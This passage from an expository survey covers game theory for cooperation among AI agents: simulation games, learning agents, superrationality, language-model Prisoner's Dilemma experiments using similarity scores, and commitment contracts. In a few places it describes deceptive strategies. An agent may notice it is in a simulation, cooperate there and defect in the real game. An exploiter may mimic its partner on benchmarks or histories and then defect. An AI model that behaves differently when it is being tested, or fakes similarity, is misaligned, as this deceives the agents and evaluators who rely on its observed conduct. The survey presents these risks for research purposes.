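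If simulation becomes cheaper, Bobble defects less often, but Alice does not simulate more often, because her probability of simulating depends only on Bobble's payoffs. Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap enough simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players in every game of a broad class where the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who can be simulated. The old equilibrium also remains, because if Bobble defects at least 72 per cent of the time, simulating is not worth its $7,000 cost and Alice walks out.

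### Opponents that randomise unpredictably

In that analysis, simulation reveals the exact action the AI system will take. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) assumes instead that simulation reveals only the probability of each action, because the system has a source of randomness that nobody can predict.

In Kovařík and colleagues' trust game, Alice and Bob each gain 20 if Alice trusts Bob's robot and it cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses 100 and Bob gains 100. If the robot cooperates with probability r, trusting it earns Alice 120r − 100 on average. Once she has learned r by simulating the robot, she will trust it if it cooperates at least 83.3 per cent of the time, so Bob has no reason to submit a more cooperative one. But at 83.3 per cent Alice expects to gain nothing, so she has no reason to bear the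 cost of simulating, and the only equilibrium is for her not to trust the robot. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation is also useless in any other game where the simulated agent observes the other player's action before choosing its own.

Giving Alice the option of partial trust can help, provided the robot cannot distinguish it from full trust. Suppose that under partial trust each player gains 10 if the robot cooperates, while Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25 if it defects. Alice then prefers full trust only when the robot's probability of cooperating, r, is at least about 88.2 per cent. Bob wants full trust, so he has an incentive to make the robot that reliable. Alice then expects to gain about 5.9, minus whatever simulating takes from her payoff. If that deduction is small enough, simulation benefits both players.

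Unpredictable randomness is less of a problem for the ε-grounded FairBot because it copies its opponent instead of choosing the best response. An opponent that cooperates slightly less often receives slightly less cooperation, so there is no threshold for the opponent to exploit.

### When simulation does harm

In a game of pure conflict, simulation can only hurt the simulated player. For example, if one player picks a number and the other wins by guessing it, the first player would rather be unpredictable.

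Simulation can even hurt the player who uses it. In this example from the 2023 paper by Kovařík and colleagues, only Row can simulate.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, left is Column's dominant strategy, so Row plays down and earns 2. If Row simulates, Column knows Row will respond to Column's choice. Left would then earn Column 1 and right would earn 2, so Column plays right and Row earns only 1, even if simulation is free. The same problem arises in Chicken, where a driver who always simulates and then responds as well as possible will swerve if the other goes straight, so the other can safely go straight.

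Simulation can also leave both players worse off. In another example, two people could earn 100 each from a joint project, and one of them would then put the proceeds in an account with a secret password. If the other could easily simulate the choice of password and steal the money, the person choosing it would refuse to take part, and neither would earn the 100. Choosing the password with unpredictable randomness helps, because a simulation that reveals only the probability of each choice does not reveal the password itself.

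### Do learning agents find the ε-grounded program?

Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, tested whether reinforcement learners would discover something like Oesterheld's program by themselves. Each agent's policy consisted of four probabilities:

- s, the probability of simulating the opponent
- v, the probability of cooperating when it does not simulate
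- c, the probability of cooperating after the simulated opponent cooperates
- d, the probability of cooperating after the simulated opponent defects

Hutter capped s at 0.999, so ε was at least 0.001. The ε-grounded FairBot corresponds to s = 0.999, v = 1, c = 1 and d = 0.

The agents did not actually run each other. If w₁ and w₂ are the two agents' overall probabilities of cooperating, then

w₁ = (1 − s₁)v₁ + s₁[c₁w₂ + d₁(1 − w₂)],

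and the same equation with the subscripts swapped gives w₂. Because s is below 1, the two equations have exactly one solution, which Hutter calculated directly. This avoided the hundreds of simulations that a single decision could otherwise have required.

The agents played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 40, 30, 10 and 0, and updated their policies after every game. They started with all four probabilities near one half. Hutter ran 100 experiments of 1,000 learning steps for each setting and compared ordinary gradient learners with LOLA learners, which account for the opponent's next update. The LOLA learners used a version of the rule that keeps the anticipation term and calculates the effect of the opponent's update exactly.

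Ordinary learners always ended in mutual defection. Hutter also tested starting them close to the ε-grounded FairBot, with s, v and c at about 95 per cent and d at about 5 per cent. Their cooperation began to break down after a few hundred steps. Against an opponent that reciprocates almost perfectly, an agent does slightly better by cooperating unconditionally, because this avoids setting off retaliation in the simulations. Both agents therefore simulated less and less, which removed each agent's reason to cooperate. LOLA learners starting from the same point cooperated for all 1,000 steps.

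LOLA learners also learned to cooperate from the random start, and ended with about 29 of the 30 points available from mutual cooperation. The result depended on how large a learning step they assumed the opponent would take. If the assumed step was much smaller than the real one, they behaved like ordinary learners and defected. Pairs averaged 29.8 points when the assumed step was three times the real one, but 23.9 when it was 30 times. A larger assumed step gave an agent no advantage over its opponent, so designers would have no reason to keep increasing it.

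The agents did not learn exactly Oesterheld's program. Both agents in each pair almost always cooperated when the other cooperated in simulation. But one often defected on the rare occasions when it did not simulate, and it earned slightly more. The other simulated less often and was more likely to cooperate after a simulated defection.

This is good evidence that agents can learn the cooperative equilibrium, since they started from near-random policies. But Hutter supplied the idea of responding to a simulation, and the agents could calculate exactly how their opponent's policy would change. They also never faced exploiters outside the small set of policies that the four probabilities can describe.

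### The same learners in chicken

Hutter then changed one payoff, so that mutual defection gave each agent −30 instead of 10. This turns the game into chicken, with cooperation as swerving and defection as going straight. Ordinary learners now reached an equilibrium in which one agent always swerved and the other always went straight. Their average payoff was 20, compared with 30 if both swerve. Small differences in the starting policies determined which agent swerved.

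With LOLA, one agent could push the other into giving way. The table shows average payoffs at the end of training for different assumed learning steps, where the real step is 1.

| First agent's assumed step | Second agent's assumed step | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 1 | 33.0 | 9.8 |
| **3** | 3 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| **3** | 10 | 39.4 | 1.0 |
| **1** | 10 | 40.0 | 0.0 |

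An assumed step of 3 did better than smaller or larger ones, so two selfish designers would probably both choose it. Their agents would average 21.2, barely more than ordinary learners. SOS, which Letcher and colleagues designed to be more stable than LOLA, did not help. Two SOS learners with the same assumed step ended much as ordinary learners did, with one agent giving way.

The worst outcome, in which both agents go straight, became likely when Hutter used the original, approximate versions of LOLA and SOS with large assumed steps. Each agent kept going straight because it predicted that the other was about to swerve. SOS did not prevent this because it restrains only the shaping term, and the error was in the anticipation term.

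Transparency therefore solved the Prisoner's Dilemma for these learners but helped them little in chicken, where the agents prefer different equilibria. Choosing the learning method can itself be a dilemma. In the tandem game, Hutter found that two SOS learners did better than two LOLA learners, but that a LOLA learner exploited an SOS learner. Selfish designers would both choose LOLA and do worse than if both had chosen SOS.

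### Why language models remain mostly untested

It is hard to find published experiments, even from 2025 and 2026, in which a language model can query or run a copy of its counterpart before acting. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld mentioned language models as a natural direction for future work. A player could show its opponent the prompt it gave a model without revealing the model's weights, and the opponent could run the same prompt.

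The computation required is one obstacle, though not for simple games. With ε = 0.05, two language models would need about 40 replies between them for each Prisoner's Dilemma. But for a task that takes hours, each simulation would repeat the whole task, and someone would also have to recreate its environment.

A second difficulty is that language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a copy may cooperate when the original defects. The ε-grounded FairBot tolerates this randomness in a two-player game. An agent that simulates the other player and then chooses its best response faces the problem of the 83.3 per cent robot, and groups of three or more may fail to coordinate their punishments.

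The most serious problem is that an agent may notice it is in a simulation. If it cooperates there and defects in the real game, it can earn close to 3 against an ε-grounded FairBot. Kovařík and colleagues warn that this may become harder to prevent as AI agents become more capable and their tasks more complicated. The other side could also hand over fake code, change the code afterwards, or refuse to share it for privacy reasons.

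The theory can still be tested on simple games, where the simulated and real prompts can be identical. One direct test uses the equivalence between joint simulation and repeated play. An experimenter could show a model the same record of moves, described either as the earlier rounds of a repeated game or as nested simulations in which only the real choice earns points. If the chance of another round equals the chance of another simulation, a selfish agent should choose the same action under both descriptions. A model that cooperated only in the repeated game would probably be ignoring the possibility that it is in a simulation.

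## Cooperation between agents that know they are alike

An agent that faces a near-copy of itself may be able to predict the copy's decision from its own reasoning, without simulating it. Philosophers disagree about whether this gives a selfish agent a reason to cooperate. The question seldom matters between people, who are rarely that alike, but it may matter more for AI agents, many of which already run on the same few language models.

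### Hofstadter's letter

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, describes a 1983 experiment in which he offered twenty friends a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma for real money. Each friend made one choice, without consulting anyone, and it applied to their pairings with all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each and two defectors earned $1 each. If one defected and the other cooperated, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator earned nothing. Each friend would earn $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected, while a lone defector would earn $95.

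Hofstadter thought that reason required cooperation. If reasoning alone settles what to do in the dilemma, it must give the same answer to everyone who reasons correctly, just as two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 both get 39 without influencing each other. Then either all cooperate and get $57 each, or all defect and get $19 each, so cooperating is better. Hofstadter called players superrational if they take into account that the others are also reasoning in this way.

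Superrational players follow the same method, but they don't always take the same action. In one of Douglas Hofstadter's puzzles, twenty people may each claim a billion dollars, and the prize is paid only if exactly one of them does. The best common method is to claim with a probability of 1/20, which gives each person a chance of winning of just under 2 per cent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, randomising doesn't help, so superrational players cooperate.

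Fourteen of the friends defected and earned $43 each. The other six cooperated and earned $15 each, but the cooperators Hofstadter quotes had not followed his argument. One had tossed a coin, and another did not want to appear in print as a defector. Scott Buresh came close to the argument but defected. He assumed that the others thought as he did, noticed that he was inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, and predicted six or seven cooperators. He then treated that number as fixed and calculated that defecting paid more, as it does for any fixed number.

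The argument works only if players are confident that the others reason like them, but likeness can also spread doubt. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf proposed a game in which twenty people each get $1,000 if nobody presses a button. If anyone presses it, that person gets $100 and the rest get nothing. A player with a slight doubt must suspect that all the others have it too, and this suspicion is a much better reason to press the button than the original doubt.

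### Causal and evidential reasoning

Martin Gardner, one of the defectors, told Hofstadter that the dilemma was like Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both yields $1,000 more, yet players who take only the closed box usually get $1 million, while those who take both usually get $1,000.

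In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because it counts only what an action causes, and the money is already in place. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box, because that action would be the best news. Fourny (2017) connects taking both boxes with the assumption behind Nash equilibrium that a player's choice is independent of what has already happened.

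The same disagreement arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose a near-copy makes the same choice as Row with probability s. Row's expected payoff is 2s if it cooperates and s + 3(1 − s), or 3 − 2s, if it defects. An evidential reasoner therefore cooperates when s is above 3/4. A causal reasoner defects even when s is 1, because its choice doesn't cause the copy's choice, and defecting earns one point more whatever the copy does.

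Evidential reasoners can point out that they earn 2 against their copies, while causal reasoners earn 1 against theirs. Causal reasoners reply that their opponent defected, so cooperating would have earned them nothing. They also offer a counterexample in which a gene causes both heart attacks and waking up late. Waking up late is then evidence of having the gene, so evidential reasoning seems to recommend setting an alarm, although an alarm cannot change anyone's genes. A common defence of evidential reasoning is that people who already know how sleepy they are learn nothing more about their genes from the time they get up.

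### A single number for how different two policies are

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, avoid the dispute by asking what the principals, the people who choose the agents' policies, should do. A principal's choice of policy causally affects the opponent if the opponent's policy responds to a measurement of how different the two policies are.

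In their game, each principal submits a policy that takes a number and returns a probability for each action. A function called diff gives each policy its number, a possibly noisy measure of how different the two policies are. Each policy receives no other information about the other. This requires much less transparency than a program game and suits neural networks better, because neither network has to take the other's weights as input.

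Suppose two players play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each player's policy is a threshold θ. Each player sees the difference between the thresholds, |θ₁ − θ₂|, plus noise drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. A player cooperates if this number is at most their own threshold and defects otherwise. If both thresholds are 1, the difference is 0, so neither player sees a number above 1 and both always cooperate.

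Now let Row lower its threshold by a small amount t. The difference between the policies rises to t, so Column cooperates with probability 1 − t. Row cooperates with probability 1 − 2t, since it sees a larger number and also has a lower threshold. Row's payoff is

1 + 2(1 − t) − (1 − 2t) = 2,

exactly what it was before. Defecting more gains Row nothing, so the pair is an equilibrium. If cooperation gave the other player 3 points instead of 2, Row would lose t by deviating.

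The outcome depends on the kind of noise. With these payoffs and bell-shaped noise, the two thresholds must be equal in equilibrium and no higher than the most likely value of the noise, so the players cooperate at most half the time. Under either kind, a very low threshold produces defection, so bad equilibria remain.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these games. A combination of strategies is an equilibrium for some diff function if and only if it gives each player at least their threat point. Tennenholtz found the same condition for program games, so a single number can support the same outcomes as full transparency. The proof uses a diff function that outputs 0 if both principals submit the prescribed policies and 1 otherwise. Each policy plays its part if the output is 0 and punishes if it is 1. The diff function thus replaces the text comparison that exact-copy programs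 perform, and its designer determines which outcomes it supports.

A second theorem covers more natural measures. It assumes a symmetric game in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects of the two actions, as in this Prisoner's Dilemma. The measure must treat the players symmetrically, take its lowest values for copies, and provide little information when its value is high. Under these conditions, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium, unless another equilibrium is better for one player and no worse for the other. If one principal earned less, it could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. This rules out the unequal outcomes that program games allow, such as one player always cooperating while the other defects a third of the time.

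### Training networks to cooperate with similar ones

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether learners could find such equilibria by building a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating is a complicated task. Each action is a mathematical function. One fixed function counts as full cooperation, another counts as full defection, and any other function is scored by its distance from the two. Each player earns −1 if both cooperate fully and −5 if both defect fully. If one defects fully while the other cooperates fully, the defector earns 0 and the cooperator earns −6.

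The policies were neural networks, and the diff function measured the average distance between their outputs on sampled inputs, plus noise. The networks took turns learning the best response to each other. In 26 runs from random starting weights, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. A policy that cooperates only with similar policies is the best response to itself, but the best response to almost any other policy is to defect, so networks that start from random weights generally don't learn to cooperate.

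Oesterheld and colleagues therefore added a pretraining step. Each network first learned to do well against both an exact copy of itself and a randomly generated network. This taught it to cooperate when the difference was low and to move towards defection as the difference rose. The two networks in each pair went through this step independently and then trained against each other as before.

The two players then reached a partly cooperative equilibrium in 26 of 28 runs. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Their payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, which fits the theorem about equal payoffs. LOLA, which accounts for the opponent's next learning step, also found cooperation in this game, but less reliably.

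Pretraining introduced the networks to similarity-based cooperation, so these runs do not show that agents would discover it by themselves. They do show that some of this cooperation can survive while both sides keep looking for better strategies. The networks cooperated almost fully at the end of pretraining, but quickly lost much of that cooperation once they began to train against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that a network trained to tell copies from random opponents may cooperate too readily with a trained exploiter that resembles it.

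### Nine language models and a similarity score

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had language models play the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma from *CoopEval*, with the same basic instructions. They added to the prompt that the other agent's decision-making was X per cent similar to the model's own, that both agents were independently maximising their own points, and that the other agent had the same information. They varied X, the similarity score, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and sampled each model ten times at each step.

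Without any mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When given the similarity score, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B moved from full defection at 0 per cent to full cooperation at 100 per cent. All six reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent, and DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched abruptly.

The other three models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated some of the time at every score, and only slightly more often as the score rose. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80 per cent, but never at higher scores.

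The models' written reasoning helps to explain this. At 100 per cent, both GPT-5.4 mini and Claude argued that defection is dominant, that the other player reasons identically, and that both will therefore defect. Hofstadter also assumed that the other player reasons identically, but he concluded that both should cooperate because he compared mutual cooperation with mutual defection before deciding which choice was rational. At 80 per cent, Claude sometimes calculated expected payoffs and cooperated. A score of 100 per cent may have made the dominance argument more tempting because it removes the uncertainty that prompts a calculation.

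Kundu and colleagues had another model classify the justifications. Maximising one's own payoff was prominent for every model at every score, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became steadily more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of the reasoning. The cooperation therefore looks mostly selfish, to the extent that written reasoning reflects what drives a model's choice.

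### How similar is similar enough?

Kundu and colleagues proposed an equilibrium concept to describe this behaviour. Suppose both players follow a strategy s and one considers switching to s′. Ordinary game theory assumes that the other player will stay with s. Kundu and colleagues instead let the other player make the same switch with probability b, the similarity. The pair is a b-similarity equilibrium if no switch pays on this assumption:

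u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, bs′ + (1 − b)s) for every s′,

where u is a player's payoff from its own strategy and the other's. If b is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium. If b is 1, the players are exact copies and must choose the strategy that is best when both follow it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let both players cooperate with probability x, and let Row consider changing to y. It expects Column to cooperate with probability by + (1 − b)x, so its expected payoff is

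1 + 2[by + (1 − b)x] − y = 1 + 2(1 − b)x + (2b − 1)y.

If b is above one half, the last term rises with y, so Row always does better by cooperating more and the only equilibrium is full cooperation. If b is below one half, the only equilibrium is full defection. At exactly one half, Row is indifferent. Kimi's answers at 50 per cent fit this well. It calculated that the two actions were equally good, then cooperated in one sample and defected in another.

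Above the threshold, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, a result that no mechanism discussed so far achieves. But this depends on the players accepting evidential reasoning. A causal reasoner would reject the assumption that its own switch to cooperation makes the other player's switch more likely. Kundu and colleagues present the concept as a description of how models behave and do not claim that ideally rational agents would follow it.

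The threshold of one half also differs from the 3/4 derived earlier, because a score of X per cent can be read in two ways. Most models took it as the chance that the other player copies their decision, and assumed that it otherwise decides independently, which gives a threshold of one half. Some took it as the chance that the other player chooses the same action, so cooperation is better only if the score exceeds 75 per cent. For example, at a score of 80 per cent, Claude valued cooperation at 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defection at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

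Full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent fits either reading, but Kundu and colleagues also ran two versions of the game that separate them. In one, they raised the payoff from mutual cooperation to 5 and a lone defector's payoff to 6, so that cooperating still lowered a player's own payoff by one point but raised the other player's by five. The threshold then falls to 20 per cent on the first reading and only to 60 per cent on the second. In the other, with payoffs of 10 and 11, the thresholds are 10 and 55 per cent. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully from scores of 10 to 30 per cent upwards in both versions, as the first reading predicts. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold unchanged, and it made no real difference to the models' behaviour.

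More reasoning brought Gemini closer to the theory. At its highest reasoning setting, it switched abruptly between defecting and cooperating at around 50 per cent similarity, but with little reasoning the change was gradual. Some models responded differently to equivalent wording. When the prompt gave the percentage by which the agents differed instead of their similarity, Gemma cooperated only at a difference of zero and Claude never cooperated.

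The theory did less well with three players. In the public goods game, a player who contributes loses half a point on balance. Each of the other two follows with probability b, adding half a point to the player's score, so contributing raises the player's expected score if b exceeds one half, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But only Gemini contributed at high rates when similarity was 60 per cent or more. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42 per cent of the time, and Claude stopped contributing. Kundu and colleagues note that at 50 per cent similarity, both of the others follow only a quarter of the time. Models that considered only the chance of both following undervalued contributing, because even one follower adds half a point.

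In chicken, some models reasoned that an opponent with a similarity score of zero would not choose the same action, so they could safely go straight. In the theory, a score of zero means that the players choose independently, so the opponent might well go straight too. Gemma swerved about 90 per cent of the time when the prompt didn't mention similarity, but never at a score of zero.

### Scores from coin tosses and benchmarks

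The experimenters simply chose these scores. Kundu and colleagues next told five of the models (Gemini, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemma) that the score came from a particular test the two agents had taken. The tests were seven published benchmarks, on subjects from expert knowledge to moral dilemmas and everyday interests, and one test based on the similarity experiment itself. The source made little difference, even though the prompt urged the models to think hard about its relevance.

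Two further tests were controls. An outside process repeatedly tossed a coin for each agent in one test and rolled a die in the other, then compared the two agents' sequences. It ignored anything the agents wrote, so the resulting score gives no information about how either agent decides. Gemini and Claude still cooperated when the score was high. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified it as noise, but they still cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when it was 100 per cent.

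The last experiment used real similarity scores. The five models answered 150 questions from each of four benchmarks: TRAIT, a personality test; MoralChoice, which poses moral dilemmas; Humanity's Last Exam, which asks very hard academic questions; and a set of Newcomb-like problems. Some scores were the rate at which two models gave the same answers. Others were a model's own judgment of how similar another model was to it, based on the other model's answers, explanations, or both. The models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma, seeing only the score. The table shows the percentage of the possible gain from cooperation that they achieved, where 0 means they always defected and 100 means they always cooperated.

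| Benchmark | Agreement rate | Judged from answers and explanations | Judged from answers | Judged from explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TRAIT** | 71% | 63% | 40% | 80% |
| **MoralChoice** | 73% | 73% | 67% | 70% |
| **Newcomb-like questions** | 43% | 55% | 71% | 62% |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** | 2% | 62% | 41% | 57% |

The best result is about as good as that of enforced contracts in *CoopEval*, and it may be close to the maximum for this group. In this game, the share of the gain achieved equals the average rate of cooperation, so it cannot exceed 80 per cent if GPT-5.4 mini always defects and all five models count equally.

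The agreement rate on Humanity's Last Exam produced almost no cooperation because the models often gave different answers to its questions. When they read each other's explanations instead, they judged themselves much more alike. On the other benchmarks, every pair scored between 62 and 99 per cent, including pairs with GPT-5.4 mini, which defects whatever the score. A model that trusted its high score with GPT-5.4 mini would cooperate and earn nothing, so the scores evidently did not measure what a player in this game needs to know.

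### A score that defection does not change

In the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues, diff compares the policies that will actually play. Cooperation is stable because a principal that submits a less cooperative policy raises the measured difference, which makes the opponent defect more.

Kundu and colleagues fixed the similarity score before the game, so it does not change if an agent defects or if its principal adds an instruction to defect after the benchmarks are finished. A selfish principal would therefore have its agent answer the benchmarks as the others do and then defect, earning 3 against every agent that cooperates because of the score. The experiments show how models respond to information about similarity, but they do not test the prediction that similarity-based cooperation can withstand selfish principals.

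A direct test would measure similarity on the game itself, with the instructions each agent will use. An evaluator could run both agents many times at different scores, compare how often they cooperate, and let them play only with those exact prompts and models. Kundu and colleagues' benchmark based on the similarity experiment comes close, but they did not use it to calculate the real scores.

### Likeness that agents infer

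Two copies of the same model may reason differently if they have different instructions. In an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), agents learned whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Kundu and colleagues report that cooperation depended on whether players expected to share reasoning, not on whether they were the same model. This is the right response if the aim is to predict a choice. A model's name can still matter. Long and Teplica (2025) found that models in a repeated public goods game changed their contributions when told they were playing against a model with their own name.

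Other researchers have let agents work out the similarity themselves. In 2025, Meulemans and colleagues described agents whose beliefs about their own policy and other agents' policies are connected. When such an agent considers cooperating, it becomes more confident, without needing a score, that a similar agent will cooperate too. Kundu and colleagues report that this can sustain cooperation that is not a Nash equilibrium.

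Meulemans and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2026. Their agents inferred similarity from a full history of playing each other, or from records of how each had played against the same set of other characters. A history of play is better evidence of similarity than a personality test, but it also lets an agent predict its partner directly. This makes it harder to tell whether the agent cooperates because its partner is similar or because its partner has been cooperative. Kundu and colleagues showed their agents only a number, partly to avoid this problem. An exploiter could also behave like its partner throughout the history, then defect when the outcome matters.

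### What models think about Newcomb's problem

If similarity induces cooperation through evidential reasoning, it should work best on models that favour such reasoning. Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and three others wrote a set of questions to measure this preference. The current version, described on Epoch AI's *DTBench* page, has 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have correct answers and test whether a model understands decision theory. Random guessing would score 40 per cent on them. The other 130 ask for the model's own view, for example whether to take one box or two, and are scored by which theory the answer agrees with.

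One question of the first kind is whether Alice, who is about to face a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, should buy and wear a sleep mask. In a question of the second kind, two exact copies play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one chooses first and the other does not see the choice.

More capable models tend to favour evidential decision theory. Oesterheld and colleagues first observed this trend with their question set, and Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found it again in its 2026 evaluations for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also includes a decision theory evaluation.

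Some answers are ambiguous. Cooper gives the example of a question about whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer when it notices that the program it is checking will train an agent to follow causal decision theory. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counts as favouring causal decision theory. But a model could easily give that answer because of its views on an assistant's duties, so the score may understate how far Opus 4.7 leans towards evidential reasoning.

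It is also uncertain whether models act on these attitudes when they play the game. Kundu and colleagues chose models that were cheap to run, and two of the exceptions in their experiment, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are small models from developers that also sell much larger ones. If the trend in attitudes extends to behaviour, the larger models should cooperate more at high similarity. Giving the same models both the questions and the game would test this.

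Enough training could teach a model to defect against its own copies, even if it began by reasoning as Hofstadter did. Ordinary policy-gradient learners end up defecting in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and two copies of one model would too if a developer rewarded each for its own score. The copies share one probability of cooperating and would both gain if it rose, but they draw their actions separately, so the update still favours defection.

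## Conditional commitments, contracts and mediators among reinforcement-learning agents

Binding promises can lead selfish learners to cooperate even in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents don't need to be alike, read each other's code or simulate each other, but something must make them keep their promises. An experimenter can build this enforcement into the environment.

### Why the promise has to be conditional

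A player who makes an unconditional promise gives up some of its own actions before the game starts. This can help in chicken, where a driver who can no longer swerve leaves the other with no better choice than to swerve. But as Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, no such promise leads to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defection stays dominant for the other player.

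*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) illustrates conditional promises with a divorcing couple. Each spouse may hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible lawyer, who cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive towards everyone else. A spouse without a lawyer can choose either action. The table gives Row's payoff if cooperation and aggression bring the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

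| Row's choice | Column hires a flexible lawyer | Column hires a tough lawyer | Column cooperates alone | Column is aggressive alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperates alone** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Aggressive alone** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

A spouse who hires a flexible lawyer never does worse than with any other lawyer, and does better if the other spouse hires a flexible one too. Two flexible lawyers are therefore an equilibrium. Two tough lawyers are also an equilibrium, but a weak one, because a spouse who switches to a flexible lawyer loses nothing. In the stag hunt, a hunter who tries for the better equilibrium alone ends up worse off.

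### Promises about promises

Conditional promises can contradict each other. Kalai and colleagues imagine two retailers who each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, which no pair of prices can satisfy. Similarly, if one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma promises to match the other's action and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of actions keeps both promises. If both promise to match, the promises are compatible but don't determine the outcome, because the players can keep them by both cooperating or both defecting.

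Their solution is to make each commitment respond to the other player's commitment instead of the resulting action. A flexible lawyer responds to the type of lawyer the other spouse has chosen, and both spouses choose their lawyers before anyone acts. The commitments are then consistent as long as every permitted pair determines one action for each player. A newspaper could enforce this by refusing any advertisement that doesn't give a definite price in response to every other advertisement it accepts. Program games work the same way, because each program receives the other's text instead of its action.

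With this definition, Kalai and colleagues proved a folk theorem. Any finite two-player game has a set of commitments that can produce every feasible combination of payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least their threat point. The commitments are voluntary, so either player can ignore them and play the original game.

In the proof, each player submits a plan that gives a probability for each combination of actions, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two plans are identical, the mechanism adds the two numbers, drops any whole part and uses the remainder to draw a combination from the plan. If either player picks their number uniformly at random, the remainder is also uniformly random, so the other player cannot bias the draw. If the plans differ, both players take their fallback actions, each chosen, at random if necessary, to hold the other player to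 the threat point.

The joint draw allows some outcomes that Tennenholtz's theorem for program games excludes. Suppose two players earn 2 each if both fight. If only one fights, that player earns 10 and the other nothing. If neither fights, both earn nothing. A draw that picks one player to fight gives each an average of 5, while players who randomise independently can get at most 3.125 each.

A later paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, extends the approach to agents with private information. Its commitments let agents reveal that information conditionally, and its folk theorem gives circumstances in which the outcome is efficient.

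The theorem does not determine which plan the players will submit, and they take the fallback actions unless their plans match exactly. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They expect the buyer and seller to do so if they can talk first, even if nothing they say is binding.

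### Mediators and contracts

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) studied mediators, which act for the players who delegate to them and can choose a strategy based on which players those are. As Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) explain in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that every symmetric game has a mediator under which it is an equilibrium for everyone to delegate, and this equilibrium produces the highest possible total payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone.

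Under a contract, players still choose their own actions. Suppose it makes any player who defects pay t to the other. If Row and Column cooperate with probabilities p and q, Row pays t(1 − p) and receives t(1 − q) on average, so its payoff of 1 + 2q − p becomes

1 + (2 − t)q + (t − 1)p.

Cooperation is dominant when t exceeds 1, the payoff a player loses by cooperating. At exactly 1, players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses a payment of 1.5 in the same game, with 3 subtracted from every payoff. Under this contract, both players cooperate and neither pays the other. Both gain by signing, since each earns 2 with the contract and 1 without it, before the subtraction.

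Separate promises of payment lead to efficient outcomes less reliably than a joint contract does. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) analysed games in which players first make binding offers to pay each other depending on how they then play. They found that the outcome is not always efficient, even with complete information and no contracting costs.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players may not cooperate even if each promises to pay the other for cooperating. If both promise more than 1, each can save money by cutting its promise to just above 1, which is still enough to make the other cooperate. If both promise exactly 1, neither gains by changing its promise, but both are indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so they cooperate only if they break the tie that way.

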